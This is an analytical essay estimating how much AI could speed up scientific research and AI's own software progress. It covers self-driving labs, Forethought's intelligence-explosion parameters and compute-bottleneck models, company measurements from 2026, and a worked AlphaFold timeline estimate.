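Replication adds little time if researchers plan the repeats in advance and run them side by side. Failed experiments add more, because someone has to find out what went wrong before trying again. If half of all rounds fail for technical reasons, a project that needs 10 successful rounds will take about 20 rounds in total. Better planning might prevent many of these failures, and this may be one of the easier ways for AI to save laboratory time.

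### What self-driving laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. Reports of how fast these laboratories work often mix throughput (the number of results per day) with speed (how soon a particular result arrives).

Chemists at the University of Liverpool reported in 2020 that a mobile robot performed 688 experiments in eight days while searching for better catalysts. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, so Hebenstreit and colleagues list the gain as about 40-fold. But the equipment handled 16 samples at a time, so the robot ran 43 batches. If the batches did not overlap, each took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as one experiment by hand. The gain therefore came mostly from handling many samples together and working day and night. Working at night did speed up the search, because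 the software could use one batch's results to choose the next without waiting until morning.

Other results in the same review show how much the speed-up depends on what is measured. A system for picking bacterial colonies handled 2,000 an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate, though each colony still had to grow first. A robot made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.7 times. In materials research, a new process for sintering, which means heating a powder until it fuses, took ten minutes instead of two to six hours. This change to the physical process made sintering itself at least 12 times faster.

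The gain from automation is usually smaller when measured over a whole project. One protein-engineering project took six months with automation, including shipping delays, compared with an estimated six to 12 months without it. Its developers thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, but they had not shown this. A company that rents out robotic laboratories claims to produce data in 24 hours instead of three months, a 90-fold gain, but by its own figures the time to publication fell only from about two years to one.

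In 2026, the San Francisco startup Capable announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman writes that the AI that designs drugs is only one of the platform's six parts. The company also built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It was still hiring engineers to connect the robots. The 24-hour figure is the company's own and covers early tests on cells and mice, a small part of developing a drug. Still, if it is right, much of the usual waiting was avoidable.

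DeBardeleben expects self-driving laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised. They help less in fields that depend on unique observations, fieldwork or very large facilities. In an estimate, *t* is the time the laboratory takes from one decision to the next. The number of experiments per day matters only if running more at once reduces *n*.

### Thinking in place of testing

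Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that an AI would do the same experiments as people, only faster. The main objection to treating their twelvefold limit as a limit on science is that an AI might need fewer experiments, a possibility they deliberately leave out. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that fast-thinking AIs would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that they could avoid much of the waiting by getting more out of old data, running tests in parallel, making each test more informative and building faster instruments.

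Good experimental design can save a lot of time. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 plant extracts kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the extracts one after another could take almost 20 years. Testing a mixture of half the extracts, then repeating the process with whichever half contains the active one, would take ten weeks.

A still better plan takes one week. The researcher numbers the extracts from 0 to 1,023 in binary, writing each number with ten digits, all 0 or 1. She prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every extract whose first digit is 1, the second contains every extract whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once. The mixtures that work show which digits of the active extract's number are 1, and this identifies the extract. The method fails if several extracts are active or if they interfere with one another, but otherwise it cuts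 *n* from as many as 1,023 to 1. Saving more time would require a test that takes less than a week.

Faster tests often measure something slightly different from the slower tests they replace. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI laboratory, built a system called Robin that suggested a treatment for a common cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed an experiment with fresh human eye cells and natural material from the retina. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get, which left open whether the result would hold in fresh human cells.

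### The Human Genome Project and general relativity

The website's example of faster instruments is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. By the website's account, the project was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the work took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment.

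The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, a speed-up of only 1.15 times, although the original plan may already have allowed for better equipment. Sequencing has since become much faster, and a single machine can now sequence a human genome in about a day. Intelligent people removed the bottleneck, but it took them decades of engineering. Sequencing was also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can break DNA into millions of pieces and read them in parallel, whereas nobody can split two years of ageing into parts that run at the same time.

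General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is an example of learning more from old data. In 1919 astronomers photographed a solar eclipse and found that the sun's gravity bends starlight as the theory predicted. The website argues that careful thinkers had enough evidence to accept the theory before then, because it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades and Newton's theory could not explain.

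The website puts the wait for this test at eight years, presumably counting from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the sun would bend starlight. That prediction was only half the right size. Rain spoiled an attempt to check it in 1912, and the First World War stopped another in 1914. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915 and corrected the figure before astronomers got their photographs. He found the error by thinking, which supports the website's argument.

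But Mercury's orbit had already led Urbain Le Verrier, an excellent astronomer, to the wrong answer. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he used the same reasoning on Mercury and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan did not exist. Each proposed planet fitted the orbit he was trying to explain, and astronomers needed new observations to find out which one was real.

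A much better thinker than Le Verrier might have ruled out Vulcan sooner, but even a perfect thinker can't recover information that the data don't contain. Tomašev and colleagues stress that records of past events mostly show which things occur together, and often can't show what causes what. If patients who took a drug lived longer, the drug may have helped them, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. Without further assumptions, more thought can't distinguish these explanations, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can.

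### How errors build up over untested steps

Tomašev and colleagues note that many discoveries consist of long chains of smaller steps, each needing its own validation. Having an AI predict the results instead of testing each step saves time only if the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each building on the one before. If an AI predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. At 80%, its chance is about 1%.

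The AI could test each step and repeat any that fail, or it could run the whole chain, test only the final result and start again if that fails. The table gives the average number of rounds each approach would need.

| Accuracy per step | Testing every step | Testing only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21 | 3 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 |
| 85% | 24 | 26 |
| 80% | 25 | 87 |

For a chain of 20 steps, skipping the tests becomes worthwhile at an accuracy of about 85%. Above that, an AI confident enough to skip them could save a great deal of time, much as the website suggests. Below it, skipping them soon becomes unworkable. For a chain of 100 steps, the threshold rises to about 95%.

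These figures make the untested approach look better than it is. They assume that carrying out and testing the whole chain takes no longer than testing one step, and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. In practice, the AI may not be able to tell from a failed result which step went wrong, and it may repeat the same mistake. DeBardeleben makes a similar point about choosing projects, which may each look plausible while all resting on the same false assumption. An AI could reduce the risk by testing only the steps it is least sure of, if it can identify them.

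Protein design gives an idea of current accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports an August 2026 campaign in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Over 20% of the designs worked in the laboratory, though the rate varied from 90% for one target to zero for another. If every design had a 20% chance of working, testing ten at once would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But the chance differs between targets, and ten more designs for the target with no successes might also fail. Attaching to a target is also only the first step towards a drug, as the company acknowledged, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

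So the disagreement is largely about how accurately a much more capable AI would predict things nobody has measured. Accuracy on well-studied cases is weak evidence of that, as the fold-switching proteins showed. A fairer test would have the AI record its predictions for a whole chain of experiments before anyone ran the first one.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

An AI that seems to have worked something out without new experiments may have relied on experiments that other people had already done. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

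According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic, which named the system ART, said an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. The enzyme was known from earlier research, so the claimed discovery was the pattern and an additional protein nearby.

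Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He had called them "jumbotrons" but had not yet published the work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had used Claude regularly for three years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the systems with it. He told Anadolu Agency that Claude also had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026).

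Mestre suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models, but says he can't be sure. He was struck that Claude had drawn on the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier published work describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, since many people in the field study similar things. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI denied their claim.

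Some human contributions are undisputed. Other researchers had already collected the DNA and run the 2022 experiment, which measured the RNA produced when such viruses infect a microbe. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples. The scientists did not publish their exact instructions, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the choice of question narrowed the search.

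If Claude had no hint of the unpublished work, the agents found the pattern in 21 hours from public data. If Claude did have a hint, some of Mestre's four years belong in *D*, and the same agents might take much longer on a system nobody had studied. To find out which is true, an independent investigator would need the agents' full logs and a record of the training data. A cleaner test would use a database nobody outside the experiment had seen.

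The 21 hours cover only the search. Nobody yet knows what ART does or whether it can edit genes, and finding out will take experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory.

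## Estimating how fast the AI itself improves

All the estimates so far treat the AI's abilities as fixed during a project. A self-improving AI would get better as it worked, so a calculation that needed a year of computing in January might need only a month by May. Whether it keeps improving at that rate depends on how hard each new improvement is to find.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, published two analyses of this question in 2025. Both start at the point where AI does all the research and hold the number of chips fixed, so only software can improve. They define software as everything except chips, including algorithms and training data. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, for instance by running twice as many copies of the AI.

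### Why progress speeds up or fades

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The easiest ideas are found first, so the second doubling might take six papers and the third 18. One researcher finishes the first doubling in two months, two researchers need three months for the second, and four need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

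Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, each three-quarters as long as the one before. If this pattern continued, the software would double infinitely many times within eight months of the start, but in practice it would reach physical limits first.

The parameter *r* captures the difference. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. One more doubling of the software therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, so

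time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes equally long. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much work, so with twice the workforce it takes about 11% less time than the one before.

This formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but they duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds a second parameter, *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles. The ratio becomes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)). At their middle estimate of *p* = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%, and at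 *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | *p* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 40 days | 435 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | any | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 29 days | 22 days | 258 days |
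| 1.2 | 1 | 27 days | 11 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 1 | 19 days | 11 hours | 80 days |

For a project lasting less than a year, whether *r* is 1 or 1.2 may not matter much, and the length of the first doubling can matter more.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to train each new model. A doubling cannot take 11 hours if it depends on a training run of several months. Eth and Davidson think developers would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Some improvements, such as better instructions or better programs around the model, need no retraining. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, but they allow that every promising approach may need long runs.

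### Estimating *r* from past research

Nobody can yet measure *r* for an AI that does all its own research, because no such AI exists. Eth and Davidson instead estimate it from how quickly software improved as the number of human researchers grew. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times (range 0.8 to 2.4) for each doubling in the number of researchers. Estimates for other fields include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

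These figures count efficiency and largely miss new abilities. Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for this, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips every year. Davidson and Houlden later broke the adjustments into steps:

| Step | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the new abilities that come from more efficient training | 2.8 |
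| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in the chips available for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Allow for improvements getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second row, which doubles *r*, has a large effect on the answer. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final figure of 1.0, exactly on the boundary between speeding up and fading, and 2.5 would give about 1.5.

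Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*. They treat equal ratios as equally likely, so *r* is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives a 58% chance that *r* is above 1, but a slightly lower range would have made fading the more likely outcome.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would grow 900-fold. They assumed that software progress would at first be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a middle estimate of 8.

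The evidence for that speed-up is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply software progress about ten times as fast. Their separate answers about each source of speed-up imply progress 28 times as fast.

The simulation also needs a limit to how good software can get. Forethought estimates that this limit is 6 to 16 years away at recent rates of progress. Part of the estimate comes from comparing AI with people, whose brains use perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what they know by adulthood. If the first AI able to do all AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, its training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. The rest of the estimate is mostly guesswork about how far AI could surpass the brain.

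In the model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or less than two years' worth of progress at the middle estimate. Progress would then stop accelerating, although it could stay fast for some time.

Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress many times under different assumptions. In about 60% of runs, AI made more than three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Within four months, it made more than three years of progress in about 40% of runs and more than ten in about 10%. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing, so making three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

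The 60% estimate depends mainly on the initial speed-up, which depends on how much research AI can do without more chips. The feedback loop adds little. If software progress stayed at its initial speed, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least six, which has about a 60% chance given the range of 2 to 32. The loop matters more for extreme outcomes. Without it, the chance of ten years of progress in one would be roughly 10% instead of 18%, and the chance of three years in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%.

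### Whether research would run short of computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power for experiments, all measured relative to today. α is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so *Y* cannot exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With equal weights this ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). The middle column below uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Forethought's simulation.

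| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 30 times | None |

Forethought's simulation assumes ρ = 0, so it has no such ceiling. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that a study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research works the same way, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

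Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing data are a poor guide to the feedback loop. They come from places where the ratio of labour to equipment differed by about a factor of two, while the loop would multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if all researchers were as good as the best instead of the average. Companies can also reorganise around plentiful labour, and economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero when they study longer periods.

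Davidson also argues that the scarce resource is experiments rather than chips. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. He points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at close to that size than ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This answers an objection a sceptic could raise, that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count and that those always use up the available chips.

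Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because a sixfold ceiling seems implausibly low to him. This is a judgement about what superintelligent researchers could do, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably disagree. He adds that the choice of value within this range matters little early on, but with 900 times the labour the speed-up already ranges from tenfold to thirtyfold. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

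A reader of Davidson's post objected to the CES function itself, because it treats labour and chips alike. At ρ = −0.4, adding chips without adding researchers could speed up progress by at most about sixfold. But the computing power for AI experiments grew about 100 million times in 13 years, while the number of researchers at the leading companies grew perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. The function's results also depend on which input is scarce at the start, so a company with one slow researcher could use it to conclude that adding billions of brilliant ones would barely help.

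Later researchers tried to measure substitution directly, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. Computing power became cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it. Using raw computing power, the researchers estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But experiments near the size of the largest models each became more expensive, and the companies kept paying for them. When the researchers counted those experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the margin of error includes zero, at which extra researchers would add nothing.

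The researchers leaned towards the second result but did not put much weight on it. They had guessed some of the wages and computing budgets, and had assumed that every company split its computing between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates algorithmic improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing power. Josephson's team tested several on a language model with 165 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Three of the improvements that help at any scale, used together, had the same effect as 3.5 times more computing power. Josephson estimates from earlier research that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, has the same effect at large scale as 10 to 50 times more computing power. An AI limited to small experiments might never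 notice the benefit of such an invention.

But his team did not run large experiments, and the transformer and its derivatives account for almost all of the scale-dependent gains it found. One invention is too little evidence to predict whether the next important one will need large experiments. Josephson also accepts that laboratories may not need full-size runs to recognise it, although experiments that leading laboratories now consider small may use hundreds of advanced chips.

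### What AI companies measured in 2026

Most of the figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working without people. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned the levels by examining Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

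The 26% that Chan and colleagues cite for August is the share of work at level 4. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that none of the work was at level 5 and that AI did at least a large part of more than 90% of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

The speed of research changed much less. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law helps explain why the gain was not larger. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster. Help with the other work would increase the speedup, but human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%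 of its own code*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours of work instead. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though researchers had more chips to run them on. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures.

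On the generous assumption that a day of agent work achieves as much as a day of human work, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its people supply. With Forethought's middle estimates, this would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Changing ρ from 0 to −0.4 would lower that only to about 1.4. Both speedups are consistent with what Anthropic reports, so we can't yet tell from the 2026 measurements whether a ceiling exists. The difference between the two estimates would widen as AI labour grew.

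One episode suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Agents also do very little of the high-level planning at OpenAI, which supports part of the argument in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. The essay argues that the important advances come from looking through data, building intuition and taking risks on large training runs, whereas agents are best at improving a narrow score by trial and error. In one project it describes, adding a few instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. A commenter replied that forecasts of a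 large acceleration already assume AI that can do this kind of research too. If so, the essay gives reasons to expect such AI later, but it doesn't show that *r* would be below 1 once it arrived.

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which an AI has to reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. But the company points out that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the laboratories. An outside check would compare similar research projects done with and without AI, and measure how long each took to reach a result that independent researchers accepted.

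### What a better AI changes in a science project

Faster improvement shortens a project most when the work consists of running the AI itself. For example, a task might take twelve months of AI reasoning with today's software. If the software doubles in efficiency every month and the project can adopt each improvement at once, the task takes about 3.2 months. If the whole task has to run on one version of the software, the best plan is to wait three months and then run it for six weeks, which takes four and a half months in total.

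This saving applies only to calculations that AI software performs. Making a language model more efficient does not speed up a simulation of a protein's atoms. The AI would have to find a better simulation method, and the estimates of *r* do not measure how often it would succeed.

More efficient software also lets a laboratory run more copies of the AI, but the number of copies grows faster than the speed of each one. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress at recent rates would allow about 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable but thinking only four times as fast. The extra copies could examine a thousand times as many candidate drugs at once, but they would help much less with a long argument in which every step depends on the one before, unless the more capable AI found a shorter argument.

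Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments needed, but it is uncertain by how much without new measurements. DeBardeleben describes a system that developed ideas as a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts stopped taking the system further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between concepts. At some point, a new experiment may be more useful than another round of thought. In another test that DeBardeleben cites, AI systems were still far from reliable at ranking hypotheses.

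Each experiment takes just as long when the software improves, unless someone finds another way to do it. Suppose the twelve-month task is followed by ten month-long rounds of laboratory work. With software that doubles in speed every month, the project shrinks from 22 months to about 13, and even infinitely fast software could not shorten it to less than ten months. Halving the number of rounds, with software still doubling every month, would shorten it to about eight months. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how many rounds a better AI would avoid, because *r* does not measure this.

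## Worked estimate for protein structure prediction

How long a self-improving AI would have taken to match AlphaFold 2 depends on what it starts with. The estimates below use three starting points: 2018, with that year's chips and archive of protein structures; 1994, with a small archive and slow computers; and today's chips with no protein structures at all. The target in each case is AlphaFold 2's median score of about 92 out of 100 on single proteins in the 2020 blind test.

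The imagined AI is at least as good as the best human team at choosing experiments, works day and night, and doesn't know how AlphaFold 2 works. It runs on its own hardware, which it cannot use to train protein networks. This separation is artificial for 1994, when no computer could have run such an AI, but it lets us count the compute needed for the problem separately from the compute needed to run the AI.

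Each estimate has a low, middle and high case. Rows marked "assumed" contain guesses, and the text gives the reasons for them.

### Starting in 2018

By 2018 the Protein Data Bank (PDB) held about 140,000 structures, so *D*, the time for gathering data, is close to zero. Research, *n* × *t*, takes most of the time.

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, gives a rough guide to *n* in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). He considers it a very good record for a researcher's ideas to prove wrong nine times out of ten when tested. One much-discussed part of AlphaFold 2 accounted for about 2.5 points of a gain of roughly 30. If that was typical, about a dozen such changes produced the gain, but many were probably smaller, so suppose there were 30.

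If each change builds on the last and one idea in ten works, testing ideas one at a time takes about 300 rounds. Testing ten per round gives a 65% chance that at least one works, which cuts the total to about 46 rounds. The middle case roughly doubles this to 100 to allow for dead ends. *The Prediction Problem*, from the Association of Marshall Scholars, describes how Jumper's team started over after the first AlphaFold and how the new system was worse than the old one for several months. An AI that kept only changes that beat its current best would have abandoned the new design before it overtook the old one.

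The same article says DeepMind tested each change on 100 proteins and ranked the results on an internal leaderboard, so the team could check its progress every day. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports that a copy of AlphaFold 2 reached about 95% of its final accuracy in 5% of the training time. For AlphaFold 2's 11-day run, 5% would be about 13 hours. If each round took one day, the AI would have 11 hours after training to study the results and write the next version.

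The low case assumes two-hour rounds. Zhu and colleagues required their network to score 0.8 on local accuracy within 5,000 training steps, compared with about 0.9 for a fully trained network. At AlphaFold 2's original speed, 5,000 steps take 11 hours. Zhu and colleagues made each step about six times faster with better software and eight times as many chips. An AI that achieved the same speedup in 2018 could have finished a test in under two hours.

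But very short tests can reject a good design. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained five copies of a model with AlphaFold 2's original procedure, two improved quickly, two improved late and one never did. If those odds are typical, a test that stops early has a 60% chance of rejecting a good design. Training five copies side by side would reduce the chance that none improves quickly to about 8%. The researchers later found a small change to the procedure that made all 15 of their next runs improve quickly.

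The final training starts after the research is done. AlphaFold 2's method needs two full runs in sequence, because the network trained in the first run has to predict about 356,000 structures as examples for the second. Each run takes 11 days and the predictions take two, for a total of 24 days. Newer chips don't change the total much. NVIDIA's reported times per step for OpenFold on 128 of its A100 chips, released in 2020, add up to about nine days for a full run.

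| Starting in 2018 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive rounds (assumed) | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Length of a round (assumed) | 2 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
| Final training | 4 days | 24 days | 24 days |
| **Total** | **about a week** | **4 months** | **20 months** |

The high case is close to the two years DeepMind took between its two CASP entries, so in that case the AI brings almost no advantage. The low case requires an AI that rarely wastes a round and spends almost no time thinking. Nobody has shown this on a problem of this size, though nothing in the record rules it out.

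### Starting in 1994

In November 1994 the world's fastest computer was the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which Fujitsu built for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory. TOP500 (1994), a ranking of supercomputers by their speed on a standard test, lists it at 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. AlphaFold 2's final training run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the time needed would have been

3 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 560 years

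That estimate covers only one run and assumes a speed the machine probably would not have sustained on this kind of network. A hundred trial runs, each 5% as long as the full one, plus two full runs would take about 3,900 years. To finish in one year, a method would have to use 1/3,900 as much computation. Simulating the physics would not have avoided the problem, since simulating one small protein that folds in a millisecond would have taken the machine about 20 years.

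The AI would have finished sooner by waiting for a faster computer. In November 2002 the fastest was Japan's Earth Simulator, at 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second (TOP500, 2002). It was about 210 times faster than the Wind Tunnel and could have finished the 560-year run in 2.7 years. If the AI had waited from 1994 until then to start, it would have finished in 2005 instead of the 2550s.

The speed of the fastest machine doubled about once a year. If that continued, the best plan was to wait until the work would take about a year and a half, then start. The whole 3,900-year project would then finish after about 13 years. Each tenfold reduction in the computation needed would bring the finish forward by about three and a half years.

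The middle case assumes a tenfold reduction in computation beyond AlphaFold 2, and the low case assumes a thousandfold reduction. Earlier results suggest that one redesign can bring a very large reduction. Trained on only 1,000 protein chains, OpenFold scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold, which was trained on over 100,000. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design needs 100 times less data than its predecessor's. The comparison is loose because the two networks were tested on different proteins, and it concerns data rather than computation.

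The data were also inadequate. In 1994 the PDB held roughly 3,000 structures, many of them near-copies of one another. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained on about 2,000 chains from a narrow range of shapes, the network scored 0.57, less than the 0.64 it reached with 1,000 chains picked at random. The 1994 archive probably resembled the narrow set. These runs all stopped early, so full training would have raised the scores somewhat.

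Protein sequences were even scarcer relative to the need. AlphaFold 2 works badly with fewer than about 30 related sequences per protein. In 1994 the main curated database of protein sequences had about 40,000 entries, and nobody had yet sequenced the complete genome of a free-living organism. If those entries had belonged to 5,000 families, the average family would have had eight members, but a few well-studied families had hundreds and most had very few. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the more recent total of protein sequences at about 7 billion.

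The AI could have asked laboratories to sequence more DNA. A million new proteins of 300 amino acids each would require reading 900 million letters of DNA, about four times what GenBank, the main public archive, held at the end of 1994. GenBank then grew about twentyfold in five years, so a million varied proteins by 1999 seems possible if laboratories had chosen their samples for this purpose. The PDB also passed 10,000 structures in 1999. The low case therefore assumes five years.

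But a million sequences may not have been enough. In 2007 a survey of ocean microbes added about six million. In the middle case, the AI would have had to wait for a collection of that size, and in the high case, for the far larger collections of the mid-2010s.

| Starting in 1994 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in computation from a better method (assumed) | 1,000-fold | 10-fold | None |
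| Computing, including the wait for faster machines | 3 years | 10 years | 13 years |
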